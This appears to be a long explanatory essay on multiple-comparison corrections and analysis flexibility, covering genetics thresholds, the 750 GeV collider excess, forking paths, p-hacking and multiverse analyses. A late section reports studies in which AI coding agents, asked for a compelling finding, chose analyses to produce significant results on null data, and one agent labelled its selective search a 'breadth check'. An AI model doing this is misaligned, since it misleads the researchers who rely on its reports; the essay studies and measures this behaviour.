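In a genome-wide scan, geneticists usually count a variant as significant only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This threshold is a Bonferroni correction that divides 0.05 by one million, an estimate of how many independent tests would cover all the common variants in the genome. A scan may include several times more variants than that, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so testing one variant partly tests those around it.

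*Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* traces the threshold to the geneticists Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas, who proposed it in 1996, before anyone could run such a scan. They based it on the assumption that there were 100,000 genes, each with five variants, and two versions of each variant to test.

Later researchers estimated the number of independent tests from real genomes. The International HapMap Consortium, which catalogued common human variants, found that testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters was equivalent to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about three billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, so *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* puts the total at 900,000 to a million.

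In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) used shuffling instead. With genotypes from British people, they found the cut-off that gave a 5 percent family-wise error rate for increasingly dense sets of variants, then extrapolated to infinite density. The resulting cut-off was about 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to roughly 700,000 independent tests. They also tried a faster formula for the number of independent tests, but it gave an estimate about ten times too low.

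The significance threshold depends on the population and on how researchers count independent tests. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* describes a scan of 7.5 million variants, which the researchers counted as equivalent to 431,896 independent tests, giving a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Neighbouring variants are usually less strongly correlated in people of African ancestry, which should make the number of independent tests higher than in Europeans. This study's count is lower, probably because of the counting method.

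Geneticists adopted the strict threshold after candidate-gene studies produced many false positives, and their results have since replicated well. But the threshold misses many real variants. Chen and colleagues simulated relaxing it to 5 × 10⁻⁷. In studies of about 20,000 people, 18 percent of the additional discoveries were false, compared with 8 percent in studies of more than 120,000. The researchers recommend keeping the strict threshold when each follow-up is expensive, as when it requires creating an animal model. For large studies with cheap follow-ups, they consider the looser threshold or a version of Benjamini-Hochberg reasonable.

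Geneticists count regions of the genome rather than single variants, so they need to adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Suppose 200 neighbouring variants are all significant because of one real effect. At a false discovery rate of 5 percent, the list can also include about ten false variants, which may come from ten different regions. Ten of the 11 regions would then be false, even though only about 5 percent of the variants are. Chen and colleagues therefore group related variants first and apply the procedure to the strongest variant in each group. The sentiment researcher would have the same problem if her autoencoder had split one concept into many similar features.

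### The excess at 750 GeV

Physicists looking for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider measure pairs of photons that come out of proton collisions. They calculate the mass of a particle that could have produced each pair, then plot the number of pairs at each mass. Known processes give a smoothly falling curve, and a new particle would add a bump at its mass. Since nobody knows that mass in advance, physicists search the whole curve.

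In December 2015, the teams running the ATLAS and CMS detectors both reported a bump in their data near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson. *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2016) reports a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations for the ATLAS bump, a p-value of about 1 in 21,000. That p-value would be correct if the researchers had chosen that exact mass and width beforehand. The global significance, which accounts for the search across many masses and widths, was 2.1 standard deviations, or about 1 in 56.

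To calculate the global figure, the physicists simulated many experiments with no new particle. They searched each simulated curve for its most significant bump, at any mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV and any width up to 10 percent of the mass. Then they counted how often that bump was at least as significant as the one in the real data. This is like recording the smallest p-value after each shuffle. Since the global p-value is about 370 times the local one, the search was roughly equivalent to 370 independent tests.

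The CMS bump was weaker, with a local significance of 2.6 standard deviations and a global significance of at most 1.2. These figures appear in *LHC 750 GeV Diphoton excess in a radiative seesaw model* (2015), one of many papers that proposed explanations for the bump. Physicists normally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery, and neither team claimed one. Still, theorists had some reason for interest, because two separate detectors had found a bump at almost the same mass.

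In 2016 each team collected about four times as much data as in 2015. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports no significant excess near 750 GeV. The CMS Collaboration (2017) reports the same in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*. When CMS combined its data from both years, the local significance at 750 GeV fell from 2.9 standard deviations to 0.8. The largest excess in its 2016 data was at about 620 GeV, with a local significance of up to 2.7 standard deviations but a global significance below one.

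Even the figure of 1 in 56 probably made the original bump look more unlikely than it was, because it covered only one search. Physicists at the collider run many searches, and about one in every 56 independent searches with nothing to find should produce an excess that strong. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) says that a significance accounting for all of them is hard or impossible to calculate. Looking only at 750 GeV in the 2016 data avoided this problem because it was a single test.

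### Decoy features

Knockoffs are a way to limit the false discovery rate without p-values. Researchers create a decoy for each real variable and check whether the real one is more useful for predicting the outcome. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to the same kind of problem that the sentiment researcher has. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, generate a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features as the original does. Do this without looking at the sentiment labels. Swapping any features with their decoys should leave the joint distribution of features and decoys unchanged.
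2. Train one model to predict sentiment from all the features and decoys together.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the absolute weight that the model gives the feature minus the absolute weight it gives the decoy.
4. Select every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the target false discovery rate. A useless feature is as likely to rank below its decoy in the model as above it, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W far below zero therefore estimates how many useless features have W equally far above zero.

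Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. He ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model and kept the 512 features with the highest average activity, since the method needs more sentences than features. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512. He concluded that about 25 percent of these features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

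The second half of that conclusion does not follow, because the method limits the share of false positives among the selected features but not the number of real features it misses. With a stricter target, it would have selected fewer features, and by the same reasoning more features would have counted as noise, although the features would not have changed.

His own numbers suggest that more than 25 percent of the features are real. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. A useless feature should have a positive W about as often as a negative one, so at most about 360 features are useless, or 70 percent of the total. The true number of useless features could be much lower, since a real feature with a weak effect will often lose to its decoy by chance.

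The method also tests whether a feature adds anything about sentiment once the model has all the others, which is a narrower question than whether the feature is related to sentiment. If two features track praise almost identically, each adds little to the other, and the method may select neither. Strong correlations between features also force each decoy to closely resemble its original, which makes a real feature harder to distinguish from its decoy.

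Useless features have a negative W about half the time, and the method uses this to set its cut-off. Enkhbayar nevertheless describes the features with the most negative W as "actively misleading".

The 129 features he did select also call for some caution. He generated the decoys from a normal distribution, but autoencoder features are never negative and many are usually zero. One of his top ten was active on only 5 percent of the sentences. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately, and nobody has measured how far off it is. The decoys are also random, and he reports only one set, so he might have selected somewhat different features with another. He reports the model's accuracy, 77.4 percent, only for the sentences he trained it on. Testing the 129 features on new sentences would be a simple next step.

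### Testing ten thousand concepts at once

Economists face a similar problem when they search text for the effects of an experiment. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, by Jacob Carlson, first released in 2025, describes an experiment in which some participants receive information about a topic, and then all participants write open-ended responses. A sparse autoencoder that other researchers trained records whether each of about 10,000 concepts appears in each response. The researcher tests whether the information changed how often people mention each concept.

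Without correction, false positives could make up most of her list, as they did for the sentiment researcher. Carlson considers the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive, too strict for exploration. Methods for limiting the false discovery rate in large problems assume that the tests are only weakly related, which is implausible for concepts in text. He instead limits the probability of k or more false positives, where the researcher chooses k in advance. Setting k = 1 gives the family-wise error rate. If she chooses k = 5, she accepts up to four false positives in order to find more real patterns.

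To set the cut-off, the computer draws one random number per participant from a normal distribution with mean zero. It multiplies each of that participant's differences from the average by that number, then adds up the results for each concept. This removes any real effect but keeps the relationships between concepts, because all of a participant's concepts share the same random number. The computer records the kth largest total, repeats the process many times, and sets the cut-off at the value that this total exceeds in only 5 percent of repetitions. If at least k concepts pass, it recalculates the cut-off for those that remain, much as Holm's procedure does.

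The mathematical guarantee applies only for small k and only as the number of participants grows. For k = 1, the proof requires a quantity proportional to log⁵(pn)/n to approach zero, where p is the number of concepts and n is the number of participants. With 10,000 concepts and 500 participants, log⁵(pn)/n is about 1,700, so the proof alone gives little reassurance for a study of that size.

Carlson suggests checking the choice of k by assigning participants at random to imaginary groups that received no different treatment, then running the whole analysis with larger and larger k. Any discovery must then be false, so if there are many more than k discoveries, k is too high. This check would be worth running even when the theory seems to apply.

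The error rate does not cover the descriptions that a language model later adds to the concepts, so Carlson has these descriptions tested separately on responses set aside for that purpose.

### The case against routine correction

Some researchers think correction is usually a mistake. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in a 1990 article, *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. Correction protects against the possibility that every null hypothesis is true and chance explains every result, which Rothman considered an unreasonable starting point for studying nature, where many things are related. He also argued that correction makes researchers miss real effects, and that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

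A related objection is that correction makes the conclusion about one hypothesis depend on unrelated tests. Suppose one researcher tests a single gene and gets p = 0.019. Another tests the same gene and nine other genes in the same patients. With a Bonferroni correction, only the first researcher can call the gene significant, even though both have the same data on it.

The objection is right that the evidence about the gene is the same. If both researchers had equally good reasons to test it, they should end up with the same odds that the effect is real. The number of tests still matters for two reasons. The second researcher might mention the gene only because it had the smallest of ten p-values, and readers would then see a selected result. Long lists of tests also tend to include many hypotheses that nobody had much reason to believe, and correction is a crude way to allow for their low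 prior odds when nobody can estimate them.

Rothman's advice therefore makes most sense when researchers test a few plausible hypotheses and report all the results. It fails for the salmon, where the assumption he thought unreasonable, that chance explains the results, was true. His point about following leads is easier to accept, provided researchers present them as leads. Bennett and colleagues want correction to be standard, but they make an exception for a lenient cut-off used only to choose a brain region to test in separate data.

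In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012), the statisticians Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima recommend estimating all the effects together in a multilevel model, which pulls each estimate towards the average, instead of making the cut-off stricter. They think effects are rarely exactly zero in fields such as education, and they worry more about getting an effect's direction wrong or exaggerating its size.

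Suppose a tutoring programme runs in many schools. Let y be the measured effect in one school, σ its standard error, μ the average effect across schools, and τ the standard deviation of the true effects. In the simplest version, the new estimate is

μ + (y − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For example, suppose the average effect is zero and one school gains 12 points, with a standard error of 5. On its own, this result is significant (p = 0.016). If true effects vary between schools with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate falls to 6 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −1 to 13. If the standard deviation is 2, the estimate falls to 1.7, and if it is 20, the estimate hardly changes. The researcher estimates this standard deviation, τ, from how much more the schools' results differ than measurement error would explain. More schools give her a better estimate of τ, so additional comparisons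 improve the analysis rather than weaken it.

This approach reduces the winner's curse, which Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg do not correct. However, it depends on assumptions about how effects vary. A normal curve may suit the effects of schools but not those of the sentiment researcher's features, which are nearly all zero. If she fitted a normal curve to all of them, the model would shrink every estimate by about 98 percent, including those for the real features. She would need a model in which most effects are zero and a few are large.

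Geneticists use models like that. Chen and colleagues tested one that calculates, for each variant, the probability that the null hypothesis is true given the data. It adds variants to the list as long as their average probability stays below the target, such as 5 percent. It gave results similar to their version of Benjamini-Hochberg for height, body mass index, and cholesterol and other blood fats. In long searches where most effects are absent, the choice between the two approaches may therefore matter less than one would expect from the dispute.

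### Which tests belong together

Every correction applies to a "family" of tests, and statisticians don't agree on what counts as one. Suppose the researcher with the ten p-values publishes the five smallest in one paper and the other five in another, and corrects within each paper. Bonferroni would then leave three results significant instead of two, and Benjamini-Hochberg five instead of six. If she wrote ten papers with one test each, she would need no correction and could report six significant results.

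Benjamini-Hochberg is usually less sensitive than Bonferroni to the size of the family. If a researcher doubles the number of tests and the same share of the effects are real, its cut-off stays about the same, while Bonferroni's halves. But it is sensitive to which other tests are in the family, as in the example of the 200 neighbouring variants.

Conventions differ by field. Geneticists correct for all the variants in a scan, but the usual threshold accounts for testing only one trait. The Framingham researchers tested many traits. When a study tests several traits separately, Chen and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the number of traits. The 2019 study of depression genes corrected only for the number of variants. Movva and colleagues corrected for the 20 hypotheses in each dataset rather than all 60 across the three datasets. None of these choices is clearly wrong, but they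 control the error rate over different sets of tests.

One sensible rule is to let the planned claim determine which tests are corrected together as a family. If a researcher will claim success when any of ten tests is significant, all ten belong in the same family. If she will claim success only when all ten are significant, she needs no correction, because each extra test makes success harder to claim. The rule is harder to apply to exploration, where she doesn't know in advance what she will want to claim.

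However researchers define the family of tests, they have to know which tests are in it to correct for them. The ATLAS physicists could simulate their search because they could list every mass and width they had considered. A researcher who has tried several ways of cleaning and grouping her data without recording them doesn't know how many comparisons to correct for.

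## Analysis choices made after seeing the data

Keeping a record of every analysis solves only part of this problem. Even to test a single feature, the sentiment researcher must decide whether to drop duplicate reviews, whether to count mixed reviews as favourable, unfavourable or not at all, whether to compare averages or maximums, and whether to adjust for length. These choices allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions of the test. If the versions were independent and the feature had nothing to do with sentiment, at least one would be significant 71 percent of the time. Because they all use the same reviews, the true figure is between 5 and 71 percent. If she lists the 24 versions, she can work out that figure by shuffling the labels.

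But she might instead look at a few plots, pick one version and run only that. Her record would then list a single test, and a Bonferroni correction for one test changes nothing. If the reviews had been different, the plots might have led her to a different version, perhaps one that is not among the 24. To correct her p-value, she would need to know which tests she might have run, which no record contains.

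### The garden of forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this problem affects many published results, even when the researchers were honest and ran only one test. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A p-value describes what would happen if researchers repeated a study many times and there were no real effect. It therefore depends on what they would have done with data they never saw.
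2. One scientific hypothesis usually corresponds to several statistical hypotheses.
3. Researchers often decide which of these to test after seeing the data, and different data would have led them to a different test that seemed just as natural.
4. So when there is no effect, the chance of ending up with a significant result is higher than the stated 5 percent.

They illustrate the second premise with an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it is about health care or about the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, she can say that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would fit her theory, and so would many others.

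A researcher who runs only one test can still have a false positive rate above the nominal 5 percent if she chooses the test after seeing the data. Suppose she plots the results for equal numbers of men and women, then tests only the group with the larger apparent effect. If there is no effect in either group, her test is significant whenever either group's test would have been, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent. Running both tests and reporting the better one would give the same rate.

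The third premise is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what researchers would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken's best evidence is a pair of studies published in the same psychology journal in 2013. One reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, and the other that ovulation changed how women planned to vote. The clothing study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while the voting study compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and excluded the rest. The clothing study reported one effect for all women, but the voting study reported opposite effects for single and married women.

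The psychologists who ran the clothing study replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier research. Gelman and Loken believe them but point out that the hypothesis did not determine which days to compare or whether to combine red with pink. A result for pink alone would also have fitted the theory.

The comparison shows that different teams make different choices, but not that either team would have changed its own choices if its data had been different. Gelman and Loken respond that a team with a fixed plan could have published it beforehand. That is a good reason to doubt the p-values, but it doesn't show how inaccurate they are.

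Some choices that depend on the data are also harmless. Rubin (2017), in a summary also called *The garden of forking paths*, describes a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if its answers are inconsistent with those to the other questions. She might have kept it with another sample. But if this consistency is unrelated to the difference she is testing, her false positive rate stays at about 5 percent. A choice inflates the rate only if researchers are more likely to make it when it gives a favourable result.

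Researchers might also accept the whole argument and reply that they are only reporting what they found. Gelman and Loken sympathise, but note that such researchers can no longer claim that a result like theirs would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

### Deliberate searching

Researchers who try one analysis after another until something is significant are p-hacking. FORRT's *Garden of forking paths*, an entry in a glossary of research methods, distinguishes p-hacking from forking paths by intent. The calculation for men and women shows that both can have the same effect on the false positive rate.

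In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn measured the impact of p-hacking by simulating thousands of experiments with 20 people per group and no real effect. They let an imaginary researcher use common kinds of flexibility to look for p below 0.05.

| What the researcher may do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
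| Add ten people per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and leave one out if that helps | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment, randomly assigning students to listen to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to another song. By choosing what to control for and when to stop collecting data, they could report that the Beatles song had made students almost a year and a half younger, a statistically significant effect (p = 0.04).

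The imaginary researcher always finds a significant result if any of the permitted analyses gives one. Someone who makes a few choices after looking at a plot will often produce fewer false positives, so 60.7 percent is an upper limit for these four kinds of flexibility rather than an estimate for a typical study. But real studies may offer many more choices.

Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worries that critics who use the word "p-hacking" will seem to accuse honest scientists of cheating, and that scientists who know they have not cheated will assume their results are sound. He wrote the post during a scandal over the food researcher Brian Wansink, who had publicly praised a visiting student for continuing to analyse a dataset after the original hypothesis failed.

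### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers can study the effect of analysis choices by giving the same data to many teams, since a single team can't forget its first analysis and start again. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did this in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). They gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, and asked each team whether the scans supported each of nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions.

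No two teams analysed the scans in the same way. The share of teams that reported a significant result was 84 percent for one hypothesis, about 6 percent for three others, and between 21 and 37 percent for the remaining five. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority. Yet many teams that reached different conclusions had produced similar maps of brain activity before they applied a significance cut-off. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the last steps of the analysis, such as how a team corrected for multiple comparisons and where it drew the boundaries of a region.

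Social scientists have also found that teams analysing the same data can get different results. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a study in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of getting a red card ranged from slightly lower than those of light-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times as high (2.93). It also cites a study of immigration and support for the welfare state, in which 73 teams analysed the same survey data. The analysis choices that the organisers could identify explained only 2.6 percent of the variation in the results.

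These studies measure how much results vary with reasonable choices of analysis. They do not show that any team made its choices because of the results, so they support the second premise of Gelman and Loken's argument much more directly than the third.

### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

One researcher can also run many versions of an analysis. In a multiverse analysis, she lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Mahale (2026), in the preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied the idea to circuits in the language model GPT-2 small.

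In this standard test case, the model should continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Software can search for a circuit by scoring the model's 32,491 internal connections and keeping the most important ones. The researcher has to choose how to score the connections, how to ablate the rest, which altered sentences to use for the ablation, how to measure the circuit's success, how strict a threshold to set, and which prompts to use.

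Mahale took every option from published software and registered a plan for 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on this task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a usable circuit.

He then converted each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. A fixed program recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, so there were nine possible statements. Two randomly chosen specifications led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, at 41 percent, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. The next most common, at 28 percent, attributed it to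 a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Agreeing on a single analysis choice would not solve the problem. The most influential choice was how to measure success, but 59.4 percent of pairs still disagreed when Mahale compared only specifications that used the same measure. Part of the disagreement is about the circuit's size, which depends mainly on the combination of ablation method and altered sentences. When he removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, 27.1 percent of pairs still placed the behaviour in different layers.

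He compared these figures with those for random circuits of the same sizes. Among circuits of equal size, and with size left out of the statement, 38.2 percent of pairs of random circuits led to different statements, compared with 27.1 percent of pairs of circuits the software found. When all sizes were pooled, random circuits looked more consistent than the software's, with different statements in only 67.7 percent of pairs, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same statement. The search does better than chance, but not well enough to establish where the behaviour takes place.

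The 27.1 percent is mostly an average of two extremes. In nearly nine in ten of the equal-sized pairs, the circuits have either ten connections or 10,000. The circuits with 10,000 connections always gave the same statement, while those with ten disagreed about 45 percent of the time. The smallest circuits also got only about 51 percent of the examples right, about the same as guessing between the two names. A careful researcher would not present such a circuit as an explanation, yet a third of the usable specifications produced circuits with ten connections. Removing them would still leave disagreement, since more than half of the pairs with 1,000 or 2,000 connections also disagreed.

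Mahale tested whether the circuits do the same thing despite looking different by checking which examples each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, but chance would produce almost all of that agreement given how often each was right. They scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when he released the preprint. The threshold also rejected 78 percent of specifications under one measure of success and almost none under another, so more than half of the usable specifications use the second measure. The figure of 73.2 percent therefore describes this particular set of specifications, and a different list of reasonable options would give a different figure.

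### AI agents as analysts

Gelman and Loken had to guess what researchers would have done with other data. Software can be reset and run again, and Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) did this in *Inference After Coding Agents* with coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code.

In one study, researchers simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers told AI agents that the team needed one compelling, defensible finding, and let them choose the outcome, the participants to include and the factors to control for. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54 percent of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74 percent, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 percent.

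Testing all 18 outcomes and reporting the best would produce a significant result at most about 60 percent of the time if the outcomes were independent. Reaching 98 percent would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must have tried other analysis choices as well as different outcomes. Its individual analyses were sound, because when the researchers ran its finished code on new data with no effects, between 4 and 6 percent of the results were significant, as expected. The errors came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data.

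The agents had instructions to produce a compelling finding, so these rates do not apply to an agent with a neutral question and a fixed method. But the agents did not always identify their own selection. In another test, GPT-6-Luna analysed survey data on immigration and welfare. It tried six outcomes, reported the one with the clearest result, and described the search in its log as a "breadth check". The researchers reran it on parts of the data. In reruns where the reported analysis gave a result at least as favourable as the original, GPT-6-Luna was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis as it was across all reruns. This is direct evidence, at least for software, of Gelman and Loken's third premise.

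Prior beliefs can also affect an agent's choices. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72 percent as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results then diverged as they decided what to try next, and their choice of which model to report widened the gap.

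Reading the reports would not have revealed this. Another AI model found no major error in 86 percent of them, and most of the human experts who reviewed a sample of 40 found none in 78 percent of those. A gap also remained when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes.

The effect of beliefs may not last, however. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and found a similar gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but none with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. But GPT-6-Luna was also the model that reported a significant result in 98 percent of the trials with no effects, so an agent that ignores an assigned opinion may still select heavily among analyses when asked for a strong result.

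Bertran and colleagues also found that instructions affected conclusions more than beliefs did. They ran four language models as agents 4,946 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. Agents told to search hard for support were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to support the hypothesis than agents told that it was implausible. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made much less difference. About a third of the runs failed an automated check for errors such as invented results, but the variation remained among those that passed.

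In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) asked two agents to analyse the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. The first reported a significant association (p = 0.0006) and the second did not (p = 0.86).

The two agents' results are compatible, although the paper presents them as conflicting. The first agent estimated that symptoms fall by 0.0045 points for each extra unit of vitamin D. The second agent's 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had mainly found a less precise way to measure the same thing. The example still shows that an agent can make an association look absent by choosing a weak test.

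Fa and Culjak argue that an agent analysing a fixed dataset can only produce more analyses, whereas a programmer's agent can run its code to see whether it works. They propose that every claim made with an agent's help should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it, and should count as a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it. An agent can now attempt a refutation as easily as it can run an analysis, so the first demand seems reasonable. The attempt would expose a result that depends on one odd analysis choice, but a critic with access only to the dataset may not notice that the data are misleading. Fa and Culjak therefore also want experiments designed to separate the competing explanations.

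### Replaying the agent

An agent can count the tests it ran and correct for them, but that count leaves out tests it would have run if the data had been different. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a famous study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which examined whether raising the minimum wage affects employment. In its original run, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and a Holm correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer significant. Even those 26 tests didn't cover everything the agent might have done. On other samples from the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests, and in roughly a quarter to a third of those runs it settled on an analysis outside the original 26.

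Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimate how strongly the agent's choice depends on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with a p-value of p.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples and runs the agent's finished code on each. A subsample is favourable if this gives a p-value of p or less.
3. She resets the agent and gives it subsamples of both kinds, with the original instructions.
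4. She records how often it chooses the same analysis again: a share a of the time on favourable subsamples, and a share b of the time on the others.

If the null hypothesis is true, a fraction p of all possible datasets will be favourable, so the agent chooses this analysis in a fraction pa + (1 − p)b of them overall. The corrected p-value is

p × λ, where λ = a / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The multiplier λ is how often the agent chooses an analysis when its result looks favourable, divided by how often it chooses that analysis overall. If the result doesn't influence the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

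One way to check the formula is to apply it to the researcher who tests whichever sex shows the larger gap. Suppose she tests men and gets p = 0.03. When there is no effect, she would choose men in half of all datasets, but in 98.5 percent of the datasets where the men's p-value is 0.03 or less. So λ is 0.985/0.5 = 1.97, and the corrected p-value is 0.03 × 1.97 = 0.059.

On the restaurant data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had increased employment, with p = 0.025. It chose the same analysis more often on favourable subsamples (12.6 percent) than on the others (7.2 percent), and correcting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.043. The result is borderline because the corrected p-value is estimated from a limited number of reruns and has an upper bound of 0.052.

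In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98 percent to 5.1 percent. In data from three real studies, where the researchers had made sure that the treatment had no effect, it reduced them from 97 percent to 5.9 percent. But the correction reduces power. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment chosen in advance detected the effect 79 percent of the time, and the corrected test detected it 49 percent of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99 and 88 percent.

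The method also has demanding assumptions. The agent must select analyses in much the same way on a small subsample as on the full dataset, which may be false if the subsample hides the patterns that guided its choice. It must also describe its analysis accurately and choose the same analysis often enough for its frequency to be measured. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with usable results, GPT-6-Luna never chose its original analysis again in 640 reruns, so the method produced no estimate. The method also covers only the agent's choices. If a person reads the result, rewrites the instructions and tries again, they add a selection step that nobody can replay.

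### Reporting every version

Multiverse analysis works whether the analyst is a person or software, because it does not require anyone to reconstruct what the analyst would have done. Readers can see whether a result holds under every reasonable choice or only a few. If it holds under all of them, it matters little how the analyst chose.

Readers seem to need to be shown alternative analyses. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people the results of an AI agent's data analysis. Those who saw a single extreme result tended to shift their beliefs too far towards it. Those who also saw results from alternative analyses shifted less and ended up closer to the middle of the range. Few participants thought of specific alternatives themselves.

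The main difficulty is deciding which options to include. Balaji and colleagues cite the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, who object that most multiverse analyses never justify treating the options as equally good. Including a worse option adds disagreement that is unrelated to the phenomenon. Mahale's circuits with ten connections are an example. He took every option from published software, but that does not make every combination worth using.

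A list can also leave out choices that matter. When Bertran and colleagues recorded the decisions in their agents' analyses, about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered did not fit their prepared categories. Balaji and colleagues therefore built software that compiles the list from the analysts' code, and a person settles the unclear cases.

Miao and colleagues reduce the range to one number, the m-value. It is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, and they estimate it by having agents generate plausible analyses. Of the results human teams had reported on immigration, 13.5 percent fell in the most extreme 5 percent of this range. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that the m-value depends on which agents produce the comparison. Adding agents with extreme opinions would make an extreme result look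 ordinary. An unremarkable m-value also does not mean that an effect exists, because all the plausible analyses might share a flaw, as they probably would for "I ask unanimous consent" in the speeches from 2005–07.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Researchers can avoid forking paths through preregistration, which means publishing a dated record of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they analyse the data, so the results cannot influence the plan. The record has to be specific. If the psychologists in the clothing study had registered only that fertile women wear more red, they could still have chosen which days counted as fertile, which shades counted as red and which women to include after seeing the data.

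Some critics think preregistration receives too much credit. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues argue that a statistical test is informative only if it follows closely from a good theory, and that writing down a poor test in advance does not improve it. In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021), Berna Devezer and colleagues argue that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid inference. They say researchers can use the same data to choose an analysis and carry it out if the calculation accounts for how they made the choice. The replay correction tries to account for that choice.

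Mahale's study supports the critics' point about the quality of tests. He registered his comparison with random circuits, but its overall result pointed in the wrong direction because it mixed circuits of different sizes. He also planned to test whether the statements disagreed more than the circuits' actual behaviour did. Overall, the difference exceeded the margin he had set, but it did not reach that margin at six of the ten circuit sizes. He found both problems by breaking the results down by size.

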